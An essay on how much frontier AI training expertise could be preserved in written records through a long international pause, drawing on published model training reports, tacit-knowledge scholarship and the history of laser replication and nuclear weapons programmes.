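# How much frontier AI training expertise would survive in writing through a long pause

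## What a frontier training run requires and what gets written down

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. To train one, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well, and then adjusts them further until it is useful. Training takes thousands of specialised processors weeks or months. The people who know how to do it learned partly from papers and code, which others can read, and partly from doing it.

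A pause is an agreed halt to, or cap on, frontier training that lasts for years. No such agreement is in force, but detailed drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be lethal if anyone builds it soon. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The halt could last decades. The draft also restricts research because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), better algorithms and hardware keep making a dangerous run easier.

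Other proposals call for shorter pauses. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its Plan A, summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two powers would pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a pause of fixed length, after which a body founded at the outset would set the conditions for resuming. The drafters therefore expect somebody to train frontier models again, but they say less about who will still know how to do it.

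### Why the decay of expertise matters

The first reason is that a state might cheat. Breakout time is an arms-control term for how long a state that decides to break an agreement would need to get from what the agreement permits to what it forbids. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, borrows the idea from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. The post proposes two to three years for AI, because the estimate could easily be wrong and the true figure should still be at least one year. Scher and colleagues treat breakout time mainly as a matter of hardware. It may be short if the chips survive, but it might be a decade or more if the world decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them.

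A frontier training run also requires skill. A state with a warehouse of processors but nobody who has run a large job on them must spend part of its breakout time learning how.

Gan has modelled how long a country would need to reach the frozen frontier in secret, depending on when during a pause it starts. With illustrative numbers, a country six months behind needs 12 months if it starts on the first day but only 5.74 months if it starts two years in, because computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan's equations include the follower's computing power, the capability of its models and what it picks up from the leader, all of which speed up its research. They leave out the loss of expertise as researchers retire or forget. If expertise does decay, the time needed falls more slowly than the model suggests, and how much more slowly depends on what the cheater can recover by reading.

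The second reason is the lawful restart. Under Plan A, engineers in 2040 would resume work that stopped five years earlier, but after a halt of decades, most of the people who had done that work would have left the workforce. Beginners would be slow and would make mistakes their predecessors had learned to catch, at a time when the drafters want the most care. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project that proceeds with "due caution" among their possible conditions for lifting the ban. If the written records preserve a great deal, they would help these beginners restart the work, but they would also help cheaters and so make the inspectors' job harder.

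### The stages of a run

Two recent accounts describe the process in unusual detail. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how the company built SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

**Data.** Developers gather web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, filter them, and split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Increasingly, they also use existing models to write new text. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon training data, for example, are synthetic. Developers must also decide how much of each kind of data to use. Hugging Face first followed published advice to make code a quarter of the mix, then cut it to 10% after scores on English tests fell. In earlier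 projects, the company had tried algorithms that choose the mix automatically, but they did no better than careful manual trials.

Testing design choices at full size is too expensive, so developers run ablations, which are small experiments that change one choice to measure its effect. Hugging Face ran more than 100 of them for its SmolLM3 model. Together with debugging, they used 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. It is hard to know how far to trust the results. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing at larger scale. Because there is always another experiment to run, the company advises setting a deadline and keeping to it.

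**Architecture and hyperparameters.** Few teams design a model from scratch. The Chinese developer Moonshot started its Kimi K2 from the design of DeepSeek-V3, and the K2-Horizon team took the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, are harder to borrow. One of them is batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. The K2-Horizon team first aimed for about 67 million tokens, because DeepSeek-V3 had used nearly that, and then tried a scaled-down version on three small models. Halving the batch cut the training loss, the model's prediction error, by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back from training, the loss fell by 1.1% on one model and 0.4% on another, and rose by 0.1% on the third. The team chose the smaller batch, but another team might have seen the same results and kept the original size.

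**The main run.** A training framework, software that splits the training of one model across many processors, has to keep those processors synchronised. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a set of course slides from Argonne National Laboratory, reports 419 failures in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors, or about one every three hours. Software recovered from 99% of them automatically. Argonne's own attempt to train an 80-billion-parameter model failed within 14 steps under three different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the model's parameters. Foreman attributes these failures to the number format used at that width of model, and recommends a long initial period of small adjustments and a cap on large ones.

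Training runs also suffer loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error. The usual remedy is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and try again. The largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks to checkpoints earlier than the latest one during pre-training. At one point the run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 and kept running into trouble. It got through only after going back to step 200,000. The team could have programmed its monitoring software to escape such loops, but chose not to so that an engineer would notice and decide how far back to go.

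Knowing when to leave a run alone also takes experience. The web notes *GPT 4.5* quote a recorded discussion among the OpenAI staff who built that model. Asked how often something looks really bad and then turns out fine, one of them guessed about half the time.

**Post-training** shapes how the model reasons and behaves after the main run. Developers use worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. They have to decide how to teach many skills without letting one spoil another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *K2-Horizon* both describe training a separate specialist model for each domain, but they combine the specialists differently. DeepSeek trains one student model to imitate them all, while the K2-Horizon team merges their weights directly, which takes a few minutes,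 and then fills the gaps with further examples. A recipe that works for one of a team's models may not work for another. When the K2-Horizon team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the variety of the model's output collapsed, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding.

**Evaluation.** Teams test a model throughout training, and the results sometimes contradict the other measurements. About 1 trillion tokens into training SmolLM3, Hugging Face found that the model scored worse than a predecessor little more than half its size had at the same point, even though the loss was falling smoothly. The team had to decide whether the gap was noise or a reason to start over. It found a bug that had given different parts of the model the same random starting values, fixed it, and restarted training. The team noticed the problem by comparing the model with saved checkpoints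 of the older one, and a team building its first model would have no such checkpoints of its own.

If a pause followed the MIRI draft, engineers could still practise most of the stages above on small models. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, SmolLM3, trained on 11 trillion tokens, took about 2 × 10^23 operations, so the draft would allow it under monitoring if it used approved methods. The largest K2-Horizon model comes to about twice the draft's limit, even though it uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 comes to nearly ten times the limit. Engineers would lose practice at large scale, where they meet faults that appear only on thousands of processors and find that a small experiment has misled them.

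Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. The main run alone may need very few of them, since Hugging Face says two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. A pause would also stop frontier teams from building models, and Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing" discipline, in which teams that build a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that build one a year.

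### The kinds of record

Every stage leaves something behind in writing, though seldom in one place or for the same readers.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | A developer's own account of how it built a model and how the model performs | The developer, with public copies | Anyone, once the developer publishes it |
| Research paper | One method or finding, with the tests behind it | Authors, journals and online archives | Almost anyone |
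| Training code | The framework, plus the scripts and settings for a given run | Public repositories; each laboratory for its own | Anyone for the public frameworks, staff for the rest |
| Dataset | The text a model learned from, or the programs that produced it | The developer; public hosts for open releases | Anyone for open releases, otherwise staff |
| Training logbook | A dated record of faults, decisions and remedies during a run | The team that ran it | Usually only that team |
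| Teaching material | Course slides, handbooks, tutorials | Universities, public laboratories, some companies | Anyone |
| Internal document | Design notes, failed experiments, reviews of what went wrong | The laboratory | Staff, and whoever the laboratory admits |

Developers vary widely in how much of this they release. DeepSeek-V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and read a long report on it. K2-Horizon is fully open, and its release includes 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 repositories of code. Even so, these logs are automatic records of the loss at every step, not engineers' notes. If a run went back to step 200,000, the log will show it, but it will include an engineer's reason for choosing that step only if somebody typed it in.

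Most of the table's private entries belong to the closed frontier, the most capable models and methods, which the leading laboratories keep to themselves. One example is OpenAI's internal code. According to the discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, staff test new models on it because they know it is not publicly available for a model to have seen in training. Published reports are also incomplete because, as Hugging Face puts it, they "only show what worked".

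If everyone with experience of frontier training left but the records remained, what could competent newcomers do with the records alone? By competent newcomers I mean people who can program, know the mathematics and have the processors, but have never trained a large model.

The floor is the level below which expertise cannot fall while the records survive and people can use them. Newcomers must relearn whatever the records leave out, and the relearning cost is the time, computing power and failed attempts this takes. The floor can differ between groups. A government that had seized a leading laboratory's internal documents would start higher than a university group that had only technical reports.

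Newcomers might also be able to ask existing AI models about the records, which could get them much further than the records alone would. The MIRI draft lets people keep using these models, and the LessWrong post on breakout time argues that they already speed up the building of their successors.

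## Arguments about how much expertise can be written down

Scholars call knowledge tacit when people or teams hold it but have not written it down, or cannot. Codified knowledge is text, code, data or diagrams that a stranger could use. The minimum expertise that would survive a long pause depends on how much of the tacit knowledge in frontier training could be written down. Engineers could still record that part before they disperse, but newcomers would have to relearn the rest for themselves, however good the record-keeping.

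### Skills that resist description

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot say how. His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) uses the example of cyclists, who know how to ride but cannot explain how they keep their balance.

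His explanation is that people find it hard to describe what they rely on while attending to something else. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* (Kimble 2013) retells the example of a carpenter driving in a nail, who watches the nail and uses the feel of the hammer only to guide the hand. An engineer watching a training run similarly attends to whether the run is healthy, while relying on the shape of the loss curve and the memory of earlier runs. The OpenAI employee guessed that about half of all alarming signs come to nothing, but a newcomer could not use that rate to work out which signs to ignore.

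However, a record can capture a skill that nobody has described. Bartholomaei (2005) points out in *To Know is to Be* that police can reconstruct a face by combining pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Computers have since learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs, without being given a description of any face. A laboratory that kept the loss curves of several hundred runs, with a note of how each spike ended, might be able to train a similar program to read them.

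The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how scientists learn from one another. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from making it explicit:

- **Somatic** knowledge lies in the body and brain, like the cyclist's balance.
- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a society. Anyone who follows the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street" has to know what counts as too close, which varies with the circumstances. A further rule about that would need interpreting in its turn.
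- **Relational** knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Somebody is keeping it secret, or has not realised that the learner needs it.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but cannot do so with collective knowledge, at least as far as anyone can foresee.

Only a small part of the expertise in frontier training is somatic. Technicians have to handle cables and processors, and reading a curve may depend on trained perception, but launching a run takes no manual skill. The collective part is larger. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge whether the loaf is acceptable, because that standard is social. AI researchers likewise share a sense of which test results are convincing and when a model is good enough to release.

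That shared sense would fade as the research community broke up, though this may matter less than it seems. Newcomers would also belong to a society and could set their own standards, and a model's prediction error on unseen text is the same whoever measures it. The loss would probably be worst in post-training, where developers decide how a model should behave and must recognise good behaviour in cases that no written rule covers.

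### Knowledge nobody has paid to write down

A laboratory could most easily save relational knowledge, which includes failed ablations, private code, and the reason an engineer went back to step 200,000 rather than another step. Collins thinks people can write such things down, at least a bit at a time. Until they do, a learner cannot distinguish relational knowledge from the other kinds, because every kind seems to require meeting someone who knows. Collins now thinks much of what the laser builders in his early research had to learn from one another was relational. So if newcomers fail with documents and then succeed after an expert visits, the documents may just have been incomplete, and the expert need not have known anything inexpressible.

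The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) take this point much further in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They complain, in a passage that Kimble quotes, that the notion of tacit knowledge "now obscures more than it clarifies". They set aside whatever nobody could articulate as "not very interesting" and concentrate on what people could write down but have not. To an economist, whether people write it down depends on the costs and benefits.

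Some of this knowledge is already in writing. Cowan and colleagues use the word "codebook" for the shared reference that readers need to understand a record. Members of a research group may know their codebook so well that they never open it, and an outsider watching them will conclude that they work by unwritten skill. The rule of thumb for counting a training run's operations is a likely example. An engineer who uses it every day has no reason to mention it, but Hugging Face has published it.

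Other groups have no codebook and can do without one as long as everyone agrees. On this account, only disputes create demand for written rules. If that is right, training records will be most detailed on the choices engineers argued about and least detailed on what everyone took for granted, which an outsider may not think to ask about.

Codification also takes a lot of work. Kimble explains that whoever writes the first codebook has to develop concepts and a vocabulary, and somebody must then keep the book up to date. Firms also have a strategic reason to limit what they codify, because competitors can copy it. Both reasons apply strongly to frontier laboratories, because their methods keep changing and their rivals would benefit from a manual.

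A pause would make a training manual more valuable, because methods would change more slowly, keeping the manual accurate for longer, and because laboratories would expect to lose staff. A laboratory that expected to train again could increase the minimum amount of expertise that would survive in writing by paying its engineers to write and to answer questions in the first months of a pause, but one that did not expect to train again would have little reason to spend the money.

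Even a well-funded manual might record the wrong things. Kimble cites Xerox, whose early attempts at managing knowledge recorded how the company thought people should do the work but left out what people had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital. A laboratory's managers could easily make the same mistake, especially if they wrote the manual after the engineers had left.

### What readers can do with good documents

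Polanyi also wrote, in a passage that Bartholomaei quotes, that without somebody's tacit understanding "all maps and graphs, are strictly meaningless". This matters less for competent newcomers, who would understand a good deal from a loss curve or a script. But the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought even skilled readers with excellent documents would miss something important.

Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a group that wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language on a different machine, and received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group proposed extensions that did not use facilities the documents discussed at length, and relied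 instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it ineffective.

His other case is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they still regularly had problems, which the fault-finders solved easily.

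Naur concludes that the experts had a theory of the program. He takes the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory knows what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it. Naur says the program dies when the team that holds the theory dissolves, even if computers go on running it. He calls re-establishing the theory from the documents alone "strictly impossible".

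Naur's evidence does not rule out a high floor on how much expertise survives in writing. It consists of two cases, which he knew from his own experience or heard about from people involved, with no controlled comparison. In the compiler case, the design suffered, but Naur does not report that the compiler stopped working. He also grants that programmers can usually make a given change in many different ways, "all correct".

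Naur also softens the claim a few sentences later, where he says that revival is costly and may produce a different theory from the original. He would rather have the new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more and possibly less. A different theory would be acceptable to people restarting frontier training, as long as it worked. They might also have an AI model that had read the whole archive and could answer many of their questions about it, a possibility Naur had no reason to consider in 1985.

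His distinction between running a program and changing it carries over to training. Newcomers with the code, data and settings from an old run might be able to repeat it on similar hardware without knowing why the original team chose those settings. They would have to change the run to build a larger model or use different processors, and the documents would help them less with that. Someone violating the pause would therefore find it easier to match the best models from before the pause than to surpass them.

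Bad patches are also harder to notice in training than in most software. For instance, the bug in SmolLM3's random starting values didn't crash the run or disturb the loss curve.

### What logs capture and what they miss

The argument that at least a large share of the expertise would survive is that training happens on computers. Nearly every action passes through a keyboard or a program, so a laboratory can log it, and copies of code, data and settings are exact. The K2-Horizon release gives some idea of how much one team can preserve. Engineers' reasons for a decision also survive if they argued about it in a chat channel and somebody keeps the messages.

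Skill can also pass into tools. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train their staff only to use it. Training frameworks have changed AI work in a similar way. Meta's software recovered from nearly all of the failures during Llama 3's training, and newcomers who inherited software like it would not have to learn to handle those failures by hand.

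The case against a high floor on how much expertise would survive is that written records don't fully capture judgment. A log records which experiments a team ran, but not the much larger number that the team considered and rejected, or never thought worth considering. A newcomer with the complete list of Hugging Face's ablations for SmolLM3 would still have to decide which to repeat for a model ten times the size.

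Ambiguous results are just as hard to learn from. A reader can see that the K2-Horizon team chose the smaller batch based on mixed results, but not how much disagreement between small models should matter in the next run. Written advice has the problem Collins illustrates with the rule about walking in the street. For example, "After a spike, go back to an earlier checkpoint" doesn't specify how large a rise counts as a spike or how far back to go.

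Much of the value of such judgment comes from saving experiments. An expert might find a good batch size after three trials and a beginner after thirty, but the beginner would still find one given enough processors. Losing this judgment therefore matters more when trials are expensive, and when a wrong choice ruins the model rather than making it slightly worse.

### Two simple models of the floor

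Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are invented and serve only as illustrations.

Suppose that a training run depends on 200 choices. The records contain 90% of them, and 80% of those records are still usable when somebody needs them. Then

200 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 144

choices survive, and newcomers must relearn the other 56. In this additive model each choice contributes separately to the result, so the floor stands at 72% of the original expertise, and a better archive raises it in proportion. The model counts all choices equally, which makes the floor look too high if people failed to write down the most difficult ones.

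Now suppose that the run consists of 200 essential steps and fails if even one is missing. This is a weakest-link model. If each step has a 99% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that they all survive is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. On average only two steps are missing, and the additive model would put the floor at 99%. For an even chance of keeping all 200, each would need a survival chance of about 99.65%. The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If all the steps were in one archive that had a 99% chance of surviving whole, the chance of keeping every step would also be 99%.

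The additive model suits the data mixture, most hyperparameters and much of post-training. A team that chooses badly in these areas still gets a model, but a weaker one. Hugging Face lost some points on English tests by putting too much code in the mixture, and the K2-Horizon team's choice of batch size made only a slight difference to results on unseen text.

The main training run, on thousands of processors, is closer to the weakest-link pattern. Better data would not have rescued Argonne's failed 80-billion-parameter model, nor would it help a team that cannot keep its processors synchronised or reload a checkpoint after a fault. Evaluation fits neither pattern well. Poor tests do not damage a model directly, but a team that cannot recognise a bad model will not know that it has lost other expertise.

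Even an essential step is seldom lost for good, because newcomers can rediscover it by experimenting. If each attempt takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time to rediscover a step is *t*/*p*. In the example, two steps are missing on average. If *p* is 10%, newcomers who work on one step at a time can expect to recover both in 20 days when an attempt takes a day, or in 20 months when it takes a month.

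Finding a fault by experiment takes the least time and computing power when the fault shows early, appears on a small machine and has symptoms that indicate its cause. Argonne's fault showed almost immediately, but only in a wide model. The SmolLM3 bug stayed hidden far longer. A working predecessor helped Hugging Face notice that bug, and one can also speed up the search for a cause. If newcomers can replace its components with their own, half of the remaining candidates at a time, they can find one faulty component among 200 in eight tests. But when a fault appears only on thousands of processors, every test may occupy the whole cluster.

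Dennis, writing about nuclear weapons, also expects delay. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop an illicit programme, but is likely to make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. Gorman (2002), in *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer*, mentions the more severe possibility of "uninvention", in which people lose a technology because they failed to preserve the tacit knowledge behind it.

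The length of the delay would depend on who was experimenting. A lawful restart could try many things in parallel on large clusters, while a cheater would have to run every failed attempt on hidden processors, and each failure would give inspectors more time to find the hardware. Under the MIRI draft, runs below 10^22 operations would not be monitored, so the cheater could practise on small models beforehand, but would first encounter the faults of a large cluster during the secret run.

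## Field studies of laser builders and nuclear weapon designers

Two sociologists who interviewed nuclear weapon designers made the best-known argument that people could lose a technology. They drew on early work by Collins, who had followed physicists trying to copy a laser.

### Copying a laser

A TEA laser sends a very short electrical pulse across a chamber of carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

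In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He asked each laboratory to name others, then checked the list against a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, grant applications, and citations of the original papers, and found none he had missed. He later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The laser either worked or did not, so he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build one.

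Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadians, every laboratory in the study had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser failed. Contact with a successful laboratory did not guarantee success. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run and gave up.

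In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins described one reason these lasers failed. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which left a long wire between it and the top electrode. The wire had too much inductance (it resisted sudden changes in current), so the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode.

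Experienced builders could also mislead their visitors by accident. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to machine them found it impossible. Another British laboratory had made working electrodes by shaping them roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had made them from lengths of aluminium banister rail.

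In these two cases, the missing knowledge could have been written down in a sentence or two once somebody knew it mattered. Scientists withheld some of the other missing knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Engineers writing for their own successors would have no such motive to withhold information, so a deliberate archive should convey more of the necessary knowledge than the laser literature did.

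By the time Collins published, one article had appeared with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory had begun building a laser from it, but had first telephoned its authors to check that the tolerances were right. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out.

He also warns that the case is unusual. The field was new, so the scientists had not learned the relevant skills in training, and he chose it because it was likely to show tacit knowledge clearly. He accepts that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

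### What bomb designers said they knew

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) examined whether the same was true of nuclear weapons, which states had documented far more thoroughly. MacKenzie reprinted the study almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

They began with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943 the idea of the bomb was clear enough for a physicist to explain it to new recruits in five lectures, and some physicists thought that little remained to be done. The first plan allowed for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but the staff also had to solve engineering problems that the physicists had considered details, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

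MacKenzie and Spinardi then interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified aspects of their work. By the 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics. They still did not use a new program until it had reproduced the results of earlier nuclear tests, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion's yield came within 25% of it.

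The designers relied on judgment where the programs were unreliable. They had to know which approximations to trust and whether a scratch on a component mattered. New designers learned mostly by working beside senior colleagues who reviewed the results, and they needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not.

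Many of the nuclear weapon designers interviewed were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress what they could not write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, whose performance is sensitive to small changes. Larger and simpler weapons are less sensitive, so judgment may matter less in designing them.

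### How each country got the bomb

If documents were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology suggests that they were not.

| Country | Start and first test | What it had from an earlier weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed diagram and description from a spy, but no staff with experience |
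| Britain | 1947–1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they had helped to compile from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known contact with weapon designers |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Shredded but legible notes left by Soviet advisers |

The Soviet programme is the closest to a test of whether documents alone are enough. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on a description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team set out to copy it. According to the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people at the design centre but eventually needed many times that number.

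The British also tried to copy the American bomb. They could list its parts and explain how it worked, but they did not always know how to make the parts. For example, none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They first planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

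Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese weapon design and still took several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and relevant software from Western companies, but by 1991, after about fifteen years of work, its designers had not settled on a practical design. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had set the programme back, and the programme was also short of skilled people. Buying equipment evidently does not always remove the need for skill, although it did with the laboratory machines that copy DNA.

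However, the same history suggests that at least a good deal of expertise can be recovered from documents. Every overseas programme appears to have succeeded with its first test. The Soviet team, working from documents, was also a year faster than the British, who had both documents and experienced people, though Stalin gave the work top priority while the British struggled to get skilled staff released from other projects. Every programme except the one at the Livermore laboratory in California, which could draw on American stocks, had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and this took far more money and staff than design. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design takes. At the least, a capable state that spent heavily could succeed with documents, but it still had to do most of the work itself.

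Livermore opened in 1952 with formal access to Los Alamos's data, but its first three tests failed or disappointed. Poor relations between the laboratories made it harder for Livermore's staff to learn from Los Alamos in person. Livermore had also chosen designs that Los Alamos had not tried, so its failures are better evidence of the difficulty of going beyond recorded work than of repeating it.

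### The uninvention thesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if people stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. People could still make the weapons again, but they would have to reinvent them rather than simply copy the surviving diagrams, instructions and hardware.

The authors then qualify this heavily:

- Everyone would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, and which approaches had worked. The first designers had to explore several routes at once, and their successors could concentrate on one.
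- Some of the skills would survive elsewhere. People who run nuclear reactors know how to handle the materials, and engineers who make anti-tank weapons know how to shape an explosion.
- A group that wanted only a crude bomb might avoid much of the work. In a newspaper article, Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, say that South Africa did this to some extent.

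They also note that going from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb seems to need less tacit knowledge. Three of the four countries that followed the United States took that step faster than it had. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, young American physicists designed a bomb from public sources. Their work is also evidence about how much tacit knowledge it takes to make an atomic bomb, although nobody built their design.

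With these qualifications, MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that the loss of tacit knowledge would delay rearmament, and they compare its effect to friction. With good intelligence and inspections, others might then detect an attempt to rebuild before it succeeded. They do not think loss of skill alone would keep the world disarmed, so they also want control of nuclear materials and a change in what states see as their interests. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex.

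### What happened when testing stopped

The weapons laboratories have been through two pauses. The first was a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the computer programs more during the halt, especially as senior staff left. When testing resumed, one underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. The designers had become overconfident during the halt, though they had not forgotten much.

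The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since the second halt began in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the number of designers with testing experience to dwindle, and asked whether those who remained could judge an ageing stockpile. An anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos took up the question in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). Staff there joked about being dinosaurs, and one senior engineer worried that younger colleagues who had never worked at the test site might not be able to carry out a test if asked. Nearly fifteen years into the halt, many of the most experienced people had gone, but the anthropologist still found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Nobody had openly challenged the reliability of the weapons.

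That is good evidence of confidence but weaker evidence of skill. After 1958, confidence rose while the errors went unnoticed, and since 1992 designers have had no nuclear tests to expose new ones. At least one loss has come to light without a test, when the weapons complex found it could no longer make a material called Fogbank.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, gave a different reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007. In his account, the knowledge behind a weapon is spread across many specialities, not just design. The specialists also need to know how to work together, and that knowledge is tacit too. An engineer, for example, has to learn which problems to take to a physicist and how to explain them. Sims calls this knowledge transactional because it lies in people's dealings with each other. He argued that after fifteen years without testing, this knowledge had changed form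 more than it had vanished.

Stockpile surveillance, the regular inspection of stored weapons, did much to preserve this knowledge. When inspectors find that a part has corroded or changed colour, somebody must decide whether the weapon is still safe and would still work. To make that decision, people from different specialities have to keep talking to each other, even if nobody is designing new weapons.

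Surveillance of existing weapons gave designers and engineers less practice at agreeing on a new design. When the laboratories began work on the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they meant to certify without a nuclear test, the two groups had to relearn how to negotiate over what the weapon should be. According to Sims, they managed it, which suggests that a group can rebuild this kind of knowledge if enough of its members are still there. But Congress ended the funding before anyone built the warhead, so the project could not show whether their design was good.

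Sims and the anthropologist both wrote from inside the weapons complex when it wanted to show that it could manage without testing. A decade earlier, many of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had wanted to show that it could not. The accounts are still compatible, because skills can die out when a community breaks up but survive in altered form when it stays together and has work to do.

### What carries over to AI training

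After 1992, weapon designers could still run computer simulations and set off conventional explosives around an inert core, but neither produces a nuclear explosion. Model builders would keep more of their work under the MIRI draft, because they could still train small models from start to finish. They would lose only the largest runs, which are their equivalent of a full nuclear test.

A nuclear test also leaves a much poorer record than a training run. The explosion destroys nearby sensors almost at once, and designers cannot put instruments where they most want them. They mostly learn the combined result of everything that happened, which several theories may explain.

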